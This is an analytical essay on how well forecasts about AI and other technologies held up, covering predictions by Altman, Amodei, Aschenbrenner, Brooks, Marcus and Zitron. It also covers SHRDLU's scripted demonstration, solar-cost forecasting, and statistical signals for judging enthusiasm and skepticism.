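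Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the first AI agents might join the workforce in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, found that this didn't happen. Programmers had useful agents such as Claude Code and Codex, but other workers got nothing equivalent. ChatGPT Agent, for example, spent 14 minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu. A lenient grader might still give Altman credit for the coding agents, since he wrote only that the "first" agents "may" arrive. Companies used agents more widely in 2026, so for other kinds of work the prediction looks premature rather than simply false.

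Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that in three to six months AI would be writing "90 percent of the code". He didn't say whether he meant Anthropic's code or everyone's, or how to measure the share. Taylor graded the claim false "in the relevant sense" and rejected line count as a measure, which is sensible because AI can write thousands of lines that somebody later deletes.

Todd suggests that when the head of an AI company predicts something "in six months", we should read it as "in six to 18 months". By that rule, AI should have been writing 90% of code by September 2026 at the latest. Nobody counts all the code in the world, so the broad version of Amodei's claim may have come true late or may still be false.

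### Two years of *Situational Awareness*

In his essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner expected more computing power and better algorithms each to multiply the effective scale of AI training by about 3.2 a year, for a combined increase of about tenfold a year. The trend roughly held, and companies invested more than he had projected.

Aschenbrenner concluded from this trend that AGI, by which he meant models that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. The deadline is a year away, and because the phrase gives no probability, it will be hard to call him wrong even in 2028. He also expected the American government to start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and that forecast is also unresolved.

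Aschenbrenner's clearest error was to expect that open models would fade, leaving American companies with a lasting lead based on secret methods. In 2026 the best models that anyone can download, most of them Chinese, were only months behind the best closed ones. He wanted companies to guard their models and methods as national secrets, but this would achieve much less if rivals could soon download something nearly as good.

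His revenue forecast has proved more accurate. He used a simple extrapolation to suggest that a single large technology company might earn AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by about mid-2026. This looked far too high in the spring, but OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that rate in July. Todd puts Anthropic alone at about $65 billion in September. The forecast was too high for one company but close for the two leaders combined.

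### Brooks and "no earlier than"

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who cofounded the vacuum-cleaner company iRobot, published tables of dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his predictions held up well but were slightly too optimistic overall.

For most of his predictions about cars, Brooks gave only a "no earlier than" (NET) year. A NET prediction fails if the event comes early, but not if it comes late or never happens. Someone who thought no new technology would ever succeed could therefore score well on NET predictions. Brooks took more risk when he added a "by" date, as he did for the first city to ban human drivers from a large area (no earlier than 2027, by 2031).

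A NET prediction is therefore informative mainly when other people expected the event sooner, as many did with driverless cars. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions about them that appeared in 2017, mostly from executives. Eighteen had deadlines up to 2025, and none of those came true. According to Marcus's *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, Musk still said in 2019 that he was "very confident" Tesla would have robotaxis the next year. In 2026 Tesla's taxis still had a human driver on board or in a car behind. This delay is far longer than Todd's rule allows, so the rule may work better for software than for machines on public roads.

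Brooks did best on how slowly such machines would spread:

- He predicted driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities no earlier than 2028. Waymo, the leading service, operated in five in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026.
- He predicted that electric cars would make up 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%.
- He predicted a lab demonstration of a robot that carries a package from a vehicle to inside a front door no earlier than 2025. He has yet to see one.

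He has a weaker case on another taxi prediction. In 2018 he wrote that a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even in a limited area, would come no earlier than 2032. In January 2025 he noted that Waymo had a service that looked and felt like this in San Francisco, "8 years earlier than I predicted". He didn't count it as the service he had described, because remote staff sometimes tell the cars what to do and because Waymo is less flexible than a human driver about where it stops.

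The remote staff do matter. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many Waymos sent requests for human advice at dark traffic lights that responses slowed and stationary cars blocked intersections. Paying the staff also reduces the savings from removing drivers. But someone who asked in 2018 when a taxi with an empty driver's seat would pick them up got a badly wrong answer.

Brooks's statements about deep learning did worse. He predicted that by 2020 the popular press would start saying the era of deep learning was over. Regardless of what the press wrote, that era had not ended. He also predicted that a generally accepted "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, as fulfilling that prediction. He was right about the date and that the key research already existed in 2018.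 But language models are themselves deep learning, as he explains elsewhere in the same scorecard, so the advance came from scaling up the approach he had expected it to replace.

Brooks also grades himself strictly at times. He expected people to be using conversational agents with long-term context by 2025, and he graded this forecast as too optimistic. Another grader might have counted it as correct, because ChatGPT could remember earlier chats by then.

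### What Brooks changed in August 2026

Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, relaxed one of his criteria, graded seven predictions early and retired his long tables.

Brooks relaxed his criterion for the prediction about 50 cities. He had meant taxis with no human help, but he now also counts services like Waymo's that have remote operators. This seems generous, because it makes his prediction easier to refute. But he didn't use the relaxed criterion when grading his prediction for 2032. If he had, Waymo's service in San Francisco would arguably have proved that prediction wrong. A grader who redefines "driverless" should use the new definition for every prediction that contains the word.

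Brooks graded seven predictions early, all dated 2026 to 2028. He called six correct and said the other, that private companies would fly tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, was too optimistic. Some of these grades are safe. For example, electric cars couldn't triple their market share within a few months. The grades are less safe for two predictions about robots, one on helping elderly people with tasks such as washing and getting out of bed, and the other on delivering packages indoors. Brooks reasoned that eight of the ten years had passed without visible progress. He will probably be right, but this is another forecast, and the predictions should stay open until the end of 2027. Slow progress can suddenly speed up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before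 the proof appeared, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

Nineteen predictions remain open, including five about things Brooks doesn't expect before 2050. The new tables keep the original dates but leave out his yearly comments, including the admission about Waymo, which readers have to find in older posts. Brooks also has a commercial interest. He is a leading critic of the humanoid robots that other companies are trying to sell, and his own company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots.

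### Marcus's predictions

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has long argued that language models are too unreliable to lead to AGI. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he sorted his predictions into high, medium and low confidence. A year later, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. If "high confidence" meant 90%, he should have expected about 15 to be correct, so by his own grading he was well calibrated.

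But many of those predictions were easy. He wrote that copyright lawsuits would continue, American regulation would remain light and "hallucinations", or confident false statements by AI, would persist. The baseline forecast of "no change" gets all of these right. Others were riskier. He predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2025, while Musk had guessed that it would. He also predicted that no AI system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, a prediction that Taylor graded as correct.

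Marcus did worse on investors. In reviewing 2024, he admitted he had been "flat out wrong" about them, because he hadn't been sure OpenAI could raise another large sum. He then predicted, with medium confidence, that 2025 "could well be" the year when the valuations of major AI companies started to fall. OpenAI's rose sharply instead. For 2026, he predicted that people would remember 2025 as the year of the "peak bubble", but added that valuations might rise before they fell. He gave no deadline for the fall, so the forecast can't be settled unless valuations crash.

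Marcus's most serious error was about mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said AI-based "world-class mathematicians" were likely to emerge within a year. Todd reports that Marcus called this "pure fantasy".

In February 2026, the First Proof challenge gave people a week to have AI models solve ten research-level math questions. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) compared this to finishing graduate school. In May, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. That summer, Schneier still judged AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians" in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026). OpenAI's solution to a Millennium Prize Problem followed in September, hundreds of other results in October, and the Riemann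 proof in November.

A strict grader could say that Schmidt missed his deadline by two to four months, but he was still far closer than Marcus. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to give people insight, and that the AI proofs don't. Schmidt's AI mathematicians haven't arrived by that standard, but his forecast didn't include it, and adding it now would be definition drift.

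Marcus changed his tone but not his main conclusion. In October, *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) said that OpenAI's results might be a step toward AGI, or might depend on computers being able to check answers in mathematics. In November, *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that it needed a talented mathematician's guidance and did not mean AGI had arrived. He is right that one proof doesn't establish AGI, but Schmidt's forecast about mathematicians didn't require AGI, so this doesn't justify calling the forecast "pure fantasy".

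A forecaster can score badly despite having a good sense of the pace of progress. In 2024 Aidan McLau made an even bolder forecast, giving a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.36, while a forecast of 5% would have scored 0.0025 (lower is better). But OpenAI announced a solution about nine months after the deadline, when most researchers were expecting to wait decades.

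Marcus has made far more claims than these. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) used Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 testable claims from 474 of his posts and grade them as of March 2, 2026. By those grades, he was right more often than wrong, especially about specific technical faults. In a discussion on frontpage, a reader pointed out that the analysis graded him wrong about a crash. Another complained that no person had checked the grades, and the dataset's creator conceded that using a language model to judge claims about language models was a real weakness. The grades also came before most of the results in mathematics.

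### Luu's review of Zitron

Ed Zitron, a writer who argues that AI is a financial bubble, has made some of the strongest claims about technology companies. Luu checked them in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* Luu owns shares in AI companies through index funds and has a few start-up investments, but had already graded futurists like Kurzweil harshly.

In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that companies including Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. He thought this explained why they were putting AI into everything. Luu compared these statements with the companies' accounts.

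| Company | Revenue in 2023 | Revenue in 2025 | Operating profit in 2023 | Operating profit in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $135 billion | $201 billion | $47 billion | $83 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $307 billion | $403 billion | $84 billion | $129 billion |
| Microsoft | $228 billion | $305 billion | $101 billion | $143 billion |

In the first half of 2026, their revenues were 18% to 30% higher than a year earlier. Luu concedes that a company could be dying but not yet dead, and Zitron gave no deadline. But Zitron's claim that these companies didn't know how to grow was about the present, and it was wrong. Luu also faults Zitron's reasoning. For example, Zitron cited an outside firm's estimate that Facebook was losing users, although Meta's own figures showed no sustained decline.

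*How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, a commentary on the review, notes that Luu found wrong predictions up to November 2025, and that most of the later predictions were either impossible to test or not yet due. In *AI Bubble 2027*, Zitron admits to hesitating to give "direct timelines" for the end of the bubble. Zitron has also said that without "insane financialization", language models are probably a $30 billion-a-year industry. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue is more than three times that, but the claim is hard to disprove because Zitron could dismiss much of that revenue as financialization.

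It was reasonable to worry about AI companies' finances. At the start of 2026, Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* called a crash highly likely, though it disagreed with Zitron on most other things. OpenAI was far from profitable and was reportedly seeking a valuation of $830 billion, about 40 times its annualized revenue. A company can have fast-growing revenue and still be worth much less than investors paid, so a later crash could prove the skeptics right about valuations but not about growth.

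### Where each side went wrong

| Type of claim | Advocates | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Nearly right about mathematics, much too early about general intelligence and driving | Right about AGI in 2025 and about robots, wrong about mathematics |
| Product reliability | Expected too much of agents in 2025 | Right that errors would persist, but rarely said how many errors would count |
| Employment | Wrong about radiologists | Right that AI would replace less than 10% of workers in 2025 |
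| Company finances | Right about investment and roughly right about revenue | Right about modest profits in 2025, wrong about growth and falling valuations |

The advocates often assumed that a program that could do part of a job could soon do the whole job. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work, and writing code is easier for an agent than using an unfamiliar website. The skeptics often concluded from a real fault that the technology would stop improving or that customers wouldn't pay for it. Language models do make things up, but people paid for them anyway, and in mathematics a proof checker can catch the mistakes.

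These examples can't show which side is more reliable. Hinton's remark about radiologists and Marcus's "pure fantasy" are famous largely because they turned out badly. Taylor points out another selection effect: people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect AI to advance quickly. AI Forecast Ledger had settled only five of its 12 predictions by August 2026, and one of those had come true. Even if the five were a random sample, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 72%. The State of AI Report, an annual review, provides a more informative record because it has graded all 69 of its forecasts since 2018. It counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong.

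Scores also depend on the grading date. In August 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users, *‘It’s almost tragic’* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported that the backlash was "validating" what Marcus had said for years. A reader comparing Marcus with Schmidt would have favored Marcus that month but Schmidt 15 months later, at least on mathematics.

Direct disagreements like that one are rare, because the two sides usually predict different things. In 2022 Marcus challenged Musk to a bet about AGI, which would have forced them to address the same question. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) wrote that other people's contributions had raised the stake to $500,000, but that Musk hadn't replied.

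## Which signals separated justified from unjustified enthusiasm and skepticism?

The most useful signs of justified enthusiasm were a long measured trend and good performance outside demonstrations. Skeptics did best when they named a specific weakness in a method without dismissing the whole goal. All these signals had exceptions, and there are too few historical cases to say exactly how reliable each one is. Press coverage, funding and credentials were little help, because both successes and failures had plenty of them.

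### Ten signals and the historical cases

A signal is useful if people could see it at the time and it was more common among claims that held up than among those that didn't. The table applies this test to six signs of sound enthusiasm and four signs of sound skepticism.

| Signal | Cases that fit | Cases that don't fit | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology has a long measured trend | Solar cells and computer chips had one, and molecular manufacturing didn't | Moravec extended a real hardware trend to human-level AI and was wrong | High, if the trend measures what the forecaster promises |
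| It works outside the demonstration | SHRDLU, an early language program, didn't, and nobody extended it to general conversation | XCON did, but the expert-system industry still collapsed | High for capability, lower for sales |
| Customers keep paying without a subsidy | Relational databases kept their customers, and most expert-system companies didn't | Solar power depended on subsidies for decades | High when present, low when absent |
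| Upkeep gets cheaper | Expert systems became harder to maintain as they grew, and most buyers gave up | DEC still saved money with XCON | Promising, but based mainly on one industry |
| Part of the mechanism already works | Chemists had designed a small protein by 1988, and protein design succeeded | SHRDLU worked in a tiny world, but its methods went no further | Moderate |
| Success has a stable definition | "Nanotechnology" changed its meaning, and its promises became hard to grade | Cyc had a clear goal and missed it | Low for prediction, high for grading |
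| A skeptic names a specific obstacle | ALPAC and Lighthill did, and the obstacles were real | Smalley's "fat fingers" were specific, but Drexler's design had no fingers | Moderate |
| A skeptic says what would remove the obstacle | The 2006 nanotechnology review asked for experimental demonstrations, and its caution has held up | Too few others did this to allow a comparison | Unknown |
| A skeptic attacks a method, not the goal | Dreyfus was right about symbolic programs but wrong, or careless, about digital computers | Rich dismissed neural networks and was wrong | Moderate |
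| A skeptic revises when the obstacle falls | No clear case | Joy dropped his doubts about assemblers in 1999, and his forecasts failed | Unknown |

A trend is good evidence only for the thing it measures, which in Moravec's case was computing power, not intelligence.

Paying customers are good evidence when they exist, but they arrive late. Someone who refused to take solar power seriously until it could sell without subsidies would have ignored it for decades.

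Claiming that a method will fail is safer than claiming that a goal is impossible, because there may be many ways to reach the goal and a critic would have to rule out all of them. But Rich's mistake shows that a critic of a method still needs a reason to think the method will keep failing, such as Minsky and Papert's proof about simple perceptrons.

### SHRDLU's scripted dialogue

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at MIT between 1968 and 1970. A person typed English instructions and questions about toy blocks, pyramids and a box. SHRDLU replied in text and moved a simulated robot arm on a screen.

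*A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) printed a conversation with 44 numbered inputs and explained how the program handled them. When Winograd told the program to grasp "the pyramid", it replied that it didn't know which of the three he meant. After the conversation had mentioned a particular pyramid, the program interpreted the same phrase as referring to that one. He defined a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and the program built one. To explain why it had moved a block, the program worked back through its goals to his original request.

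SHRDLU combined a grammar of English, rules about the meanings of words, and a list of facts about the scene. The command "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" has two readings. Either the pyramid is already on a block and should go into the box, or the block is in the box and the pyramid should go on top of it. The program checked both readings against its facts and rejected the one that didn't match the scene.

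This was a real achievement, but it depended on a world with only a few objects, about which the program had complete information. Even there, its knowledge was limited. When Winograd asked whether a pyramid could support another pyramid, it replied that it didn't know, because there was no example on the table. When he told it to stack two pyramids, it tried and failed.

The printed conversation made SHRDLU look more capable than it was. In *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991), Winograd said he had worked through the dialogue "line by line". He said SHRDLU would probably answer a visitor's question if it was close to one of the printed ones, but he had never tried to make the program reliable enough for other people to use. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that Winograd later became a critic of the program and turned away from AI research.

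It is now hard to check how well SHRDLU worked. According to Affine Layer, a website with a version visitors can try, the surviving source code reproduces only part of the famous conversation. Another surviving program replays the whole conversation from recorded text and block movements. The recording came from SHRDLU's actual output, so the replay isn't evidence of fraud.

A scripted demonstration misleads people who treat it as a random sample. Suppose a program can handle 60% of the questions strangers would ask. Its chance of handling 44 random questions in a row is 0.6⁴⁴, less than one in a billion. A reader who thought the questions were random would conclude that the program could handle far more than 60%. But if its author chose the questions and fixed the program whenever it failed, 44 good answers show only that it can handle those 44 questions.

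Winograd warned in 1973 that the "surface appearance" of a program's output "can be deceptive". His examples, ELIZA and STUDENT, were earlier programs that impressed people because their developers had carefully restricted what the programs had to understand. A better test would have let strangers choose the questions and counted the failures. It would also have needed many questions, since 50 orders were too few to reveal XCON's faults.

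### Solar power and the pessimistic experts

Most experts in this history were too optimistic about the technologies they studied. Solar power is an important exception, because its price fell much faster than specialists expected, even though they could see that it had been falling for a long time.

Solar cells cost about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. From 1980 the price of solar modules, the panels that people install, fell by about 10% a year. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected falls averaged 2.6% a year and were all below 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year.

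These differences compound. After ten years, a price that falls 2.6% a year is 23% lower, one that falls 6% a year is 46% lower, and one that falls 15% a year is 80% lower.

The 2,905 projections came from only nine research teams, so many of them were not independent. The teams also called them projections, meaning results that follow from certain assumptions, and did not intend them as forecasts. But governments use such models to plan climate policy, and many of the assumptions were too pessimistic. Modelers often set a "floor" below which the price of solar power could not fall, partly to prevent implausibly fast construction of solar plants in their models. Actual prices repeatedly fell below these floors.

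Enthusiasts also underestimated how far costs would fall. Ramez Naam, a writer who had forecast rapid progress in 2011, found in *Solar's Future is Insanely Cheap* (2020) that solar power cost less than half what he had expected and less than a quarter of what the International Energy Agency had forecast in 2010. Wind power also became cheaper than specialists expected. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that experts surveyed in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be half what another group had predicted in 2015.

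The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in ten years. AI researchers who exaggerate to win grants face the opposite pressure. Gambhir's explanation is only one researcher's view, but the errors have continued. According to a review of 40 studies described in the trade publication pv magazine, a few tracked the fall in the price of large solar plants from 2020 to 2022, but none foresaw the steep drop that followed.

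### Would extending the trend have worked better?

The simplest alternative to asking experts is to assume that a cost will keep changing at its past average rate. If μ is the average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost, then

predicted cost in *h* years = current cost × e^(μ*h*)

For solar modules μ was about −0.10, so the formula predicts that in ten years they will cost e⁻¹, or 37%, of their current price.

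Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this rule on 53 technologies, including chemicals, computer parts and household appliances. For various past dates, they used only the previous six years of data to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, then compared the 6,391 forecasts with what happened.

Their main result was that the size of the errors was predictable. If a forecaster uses *m* past yearly changes, the average squared error grows roughly in proportion to

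*h* + *h*²/*m*

The first part of the error comes from unpredictable good and bad years, whose effects accumulate, and the second from misjudging the trend. With five past changes, the formula gives 10 for a five-year forecast and 100 for a 20-year forecast, so the typical error on a logarithmic scale is √10, or about three, times as large for the longer forecast. Forecasts more than about 11 years ahead also tended to be slightly too optimistic.

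Farmer and Lafond could state probabilities because they knew the size of the errors. From 33 yearly changes in solar prices, they estimated only about a 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

Farmer and Lafond started their test with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power and crude oil. They decided which to drop using each technology's full history, including later years that a forecaster in the past could not have known about. Their results therefore show that trends are fairly reliable for technologies known to improve, but not how to identify those technologies in advance. This weakness matters for judging new technologies because Way and colleagues estimate that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant.

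*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts from experts with forecasts from four statistical models. The forecasts were for the 2019 costs of six energy technologies and were made as much as ten years earlier. The models' central forecasts were closer to the actual cost for five of the six. The models' ranges were also more likely to include the actual cost, partly because the experts' ranges were too narrow. But both the models and the experts overestimated the costs of five of the six technologies.

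Six related technologies in one decade are a small sample. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an article from the Italian climate research center CMCC, the researchers warn against concluding that models are better in general. The studies also aren't fully independent, since J. Doyne Farmer coauthored the 2015 and 2022 papers and Rupert Way coauthored the 2021 and 2022 ones.

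Experts are sometimes too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. Nuclear costs had been rising while solar costs were falling, so paying more attention to the trend would have improved forecasts of both.

### When a trend bends

The rule above assumes that costs depend only on time. Under Wright's law, costs instead fall by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) puts that percentage at 23% for solar modules. Electricity from solar power grew by an average of 44% a year over about 30 years. If total production of modules grew at the same rate, Wright's law implies that their costs would have fallen by about 13% a year.

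Way and colleagues used Wright's law to make forecasts from past dates, and most of the actual costs of solar power, wind power and batteries fell within the forecast ranges. However, the forecasts used the amounts that companies later built, which a forecaster at the time would also have had to predict.

Solar production may now be growing more slowly. pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026) reports that solar power supplied more than 8% of the world's electricity in 2025. pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026), which uses an industry group's figures, reports that installations grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, and may soon shrink for the first time in more than 20 years. (The titles give different totals for the same year, so anyone forecasting installations should say whose count to use.)

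The world had about 3,000 gigawatts of solar capacity in early 2026. Adding another 660 in a year would increase the total by 22%, so Wright's law would imply that costs fall by only about 7% a year. Someone who extended the 15% annual fall of the 2010s would be too optimistic.

### Media, money and credentials

The amount of attention a technology gets is a poor guide to whether its promises will come true. Haigh's article in Communications of the ACM charts how often English-language books used certain phrases. In the late 1980s, "expert systems" was as common as "artificial intelligence", just before the industry collapsed. By 2010, references to AI had fallen to less than a third of their peak and were still falling, just before neural networks transformed the field. But betting on neglected ideas would be no better, because most of them stay neglected for good reasons.

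Funding is harder to interpret because it can help cause success. Subsidies for solar power increased production, which probably lowered costs. But Japan and the United States spent heavily on AI in the 1980s without getting the machines they hoped for. Funding is more useful for interpreting failure, as with molecular manufacturing.

**Credentials.** Simon, Minsky and Feigenbaum all won the Turing Award and made forecasts that were far too optimistic. Smalley already had a Nobel Prize when he made both a bad argument against assemblers and a later, better one. Turing Awards weren't a reliable guide to promising research either. Feigenbaum received his in 1994, after the expert-system boom had ended, and the committees then gave none for AI from 1995 to 2010, while researchers were developing the neural networks that later dominated the field.

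Expertise may be more useful for narrower questions. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, a 2024 study, asked experts how complex a technology's parts were and how much customization they needed, then used the answers to estimate how fast costs would fall. For wind power and two kinds of solar power, the estimated ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83% to 100%. These are only three technologies, and the researchers already knew the results. But the idea also fits expert systems, which needed a different set of rules for every customer.

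Financial interest can't separate the accurate forecasters from the inaccurate ones, because almost everyone who knew much about these technologies had some stake in them. Feigenbaum and Smalley both had a stake in the positions they took, but so did Polit, who worked for DEC and still wrote honestly about XCON's upkeep. A stake is still a good reason to ask for evidence that other people can check.

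### How much is one signal worth?

Suppose five technologies succeeded and five failed. A signal was present in four of the successes but only one of the failures. The likelihood ratio is the share of successes with the signal divided by the share of failures with it:

(4/5) ÷ (1/5) = 4

Multiplying this ratio by the odds of success before the signal was known gives the updated odds. If a technology had a 25% chance, its odds were 1 to 3. If the signal is present, the odds become 4 to 3, or a 57% chance. If the signal is absent, the ratio is (1/5) ÷ (4/5), or one quarter, and the odds become 1 to 12, or about an 8% chance.

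These numbers look precise, but they depend on only ten cases. If a second failure turned out to have the signal, the likelihood ratio would drop from 4 to 2. The usual approximation gives the logarithm of the ratio a standard error of

√(1/4 − 1/5 + 1/1 − 1/5) ≈ 0.92

This puts the 95% range for the ratio between about 0.7 and 24. The technology that started with a 25% chance could therefore have between an 18% and an 89% chance after the signal appears. Because the range includes values below 1, the signal might even slightly lower the chance.

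Combining signals doesn't easily solve the problem. Two signals that each quadruple the odds together multiply them by 16 only if they provide independent evidence. Repeat customers and good performance outside a demonstration usually go together, because customers rarely keep paying for something that works only in a demonstration. Counting both in full would exaggerate the evidence.

### Hindsight

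Signals that fit past cases are much easier to find than signals that will work on new ones. Suppose a worthless signal happened to be present in five of the ten technologies above. The chance that at least four of those five were successes is 26/252, or about 10%. Someone who tried ten independent signals like this would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one that fit that well. The table of historical cases also has ten signals, so some of them may fit only by luck.

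Hindsight also affects how people apply a signal. Lighthill's combinatorial explosion now looks like a specific obstacle, partly because it did cause trouble. If computers had quickly overcome it, a critic today might call it a vague complaint about complexity. The signal "part of the mechanism already works" is even more open to interpretation, since one person may see a ribosome as a partial version of Drexler's assembler and another may see it as a completely different machine.

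SHRDLU's weaknesses also seem more obvious now than they did at the time. *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias*, an online discussion, notes that the program appeared when Fortran, one of the first widely used programming languages, was only about 15 years old. It was extremely impressive by the standards of the day. Researchers had seen few programs that could handle difficult sentences about blocks but not ordinary conversation, so it wasn't foolish to hope that Winograd's methods would extend further.

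A fairer study would define each signal in advance, then ask people who didn't know how a technology turned out to judge whether the signal was present. This would be difficult with famous cases like solar power and expert systems, because almost everyone knows what happened to them.

### Applying the signals to AI since 2022

The table of historical cases leaves out AI from 2022 to 2026, so recent AI can serve as a rough check. For skeptics, a "pass" means they showed the signal, not that their forecasts were right.

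| Signal | AI from 2022 to 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long measured trend | Computing power, test scores and the length of software tasks AI can complete all rose | Pass for software and mathematics, unclear for AGI |
| Works outside the demonstration | AI wrote useful software and proved new theorems, but office agents did badly in 2025 | Pass for software and mathematics, unclear elsewhere |
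| Repeat customers without a subsidy | OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue grew enormously, but OpenAI began 2026 far from profitable | Unclear |
| Cheaper upkeep | Nobody has to write a model's rules by hand, but companies keep paying to train new models | Unclear |
| Part of the mechanism works | AI already does some of the work of AI research | Pass |
| Stable definition of success | Forecasters use different definitions of AGI | Fail |
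| Skeptics name a specific obstacle | Marcus named confident false statements by language models | Pass |
| Skeptics say what would remove it | Marcus offered bets with listed tasks, but skeptics rarely said how few errors would satisfy them | Mostly fail |
| Skeptics attack a method, not the goal | Marcus criticized language models but also called AI mathematicians "pure fantasy" | Unclear |
| Skeptics revise | Marcus admitted his error about investors, while Brooks did not count Waymo's taxis against his forecast | Unclear |

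The signals worked fairly well in mathematics. When Marcus dismissed Schmidt's forecast in July 2025, scores on hard mathematics tests had been rising quickly, and that same month AI reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Someone who looked for a measured trend and a working partial version would have taken Schmidt more seriously than Marcus did. The signals also supported Brooks's doubts about robots that deliver packages indoors, since he had yet to see even a laboratory demonstration.

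Brooks attacked a method when he predicted that the press would soon declare the era of deep learning over, and he was as wrong about neural networks as Rich had been in 1983. Marcus named a real obstacle, but customers and mathematicians found ways around it, so a skeptic who identifies an obstacle should also ask whether people can work around it.

The commercial signals would have been of little use in early 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, because language models had few paying customers. Anyone who waited for strong sales would have missed the start of the boom. Trends were available earlier, and participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament struggled to make more accurate forecasts than they would have made by extrapolating those trends.

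Recent AI isn't a completely fair test, because anyone choosing signals in 2026 already knows how the past four years turned out. A better test would be to define the signals now and apply them to claims whose deadlines fall in 2027 or later.

AGI is the hardest case because the measured trends cover only part of what it would require. The length of software tasks that AI can complete is a more direct measure than Moravec's computing power, since it is based on work that people do. But it covers mainly software, so a forecaster who extends it to every intellectual job has to explain why the trend would also hold for other work.

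## How much should past failures lower belief in today's AGI claims?

Failed forecasts are a good reason to give little weight to announcements that AGI is near, but a much weaker reason to think that AGI is far away. People who say "we have heard this before" often treat these as the same conclusion, though they need different evidence.

### The argument and its premises

The argument runs roughly as follows:

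1. For seventy years, people have repeatedly predicted that AGI would arrive soon.
2. Those predictions were wrong.
3. Today's predictions have the same causes as the old ones.
4. So today's predictions are probably wrong too.

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) gives a well-known account of this history. Apparent breakthroughs lead researchers to predict rapid progress and "true AI", governments and companies fund the work, and then an AI winter follows. The paper uses the 1980s boom as an example.

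But there were fewer false alarms about AGI than this suggests. Muehlhauser dates the peak of AI hype to 1956–1973, and the 1980s boom was mostly about narrow products. A 1982 article in Fortune opened by comparing genuine machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, but most of it described how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. The collapse of expert systems is therefore a poor precedent for claims about AGI, though it is useful for judging a company's promise that AI agents will soon do its paperwork.

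The old predictions whose deadlines have passed were wrong, but many deadlines haven't passed yet. The failed forecasts in Armstrong and Sotala's collection looked much like the rest, but forecasts can have similar dates for very different reasons.

It is hardest to show that today's predictions have the same causes as the failed ones. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* tries to do this by blaming overoptimism on fallacies in how people talk about AI and in their intuitions about intelligence. The Fortune article described one such mistake, the "first-step fallacy" of assuming that success with a simple system is the first step toward a practical, intelligent machine. The old failures are relevant if forecasters are still making that mistake, but less relevant to a forecast that relies on measurements of the work AI already does.

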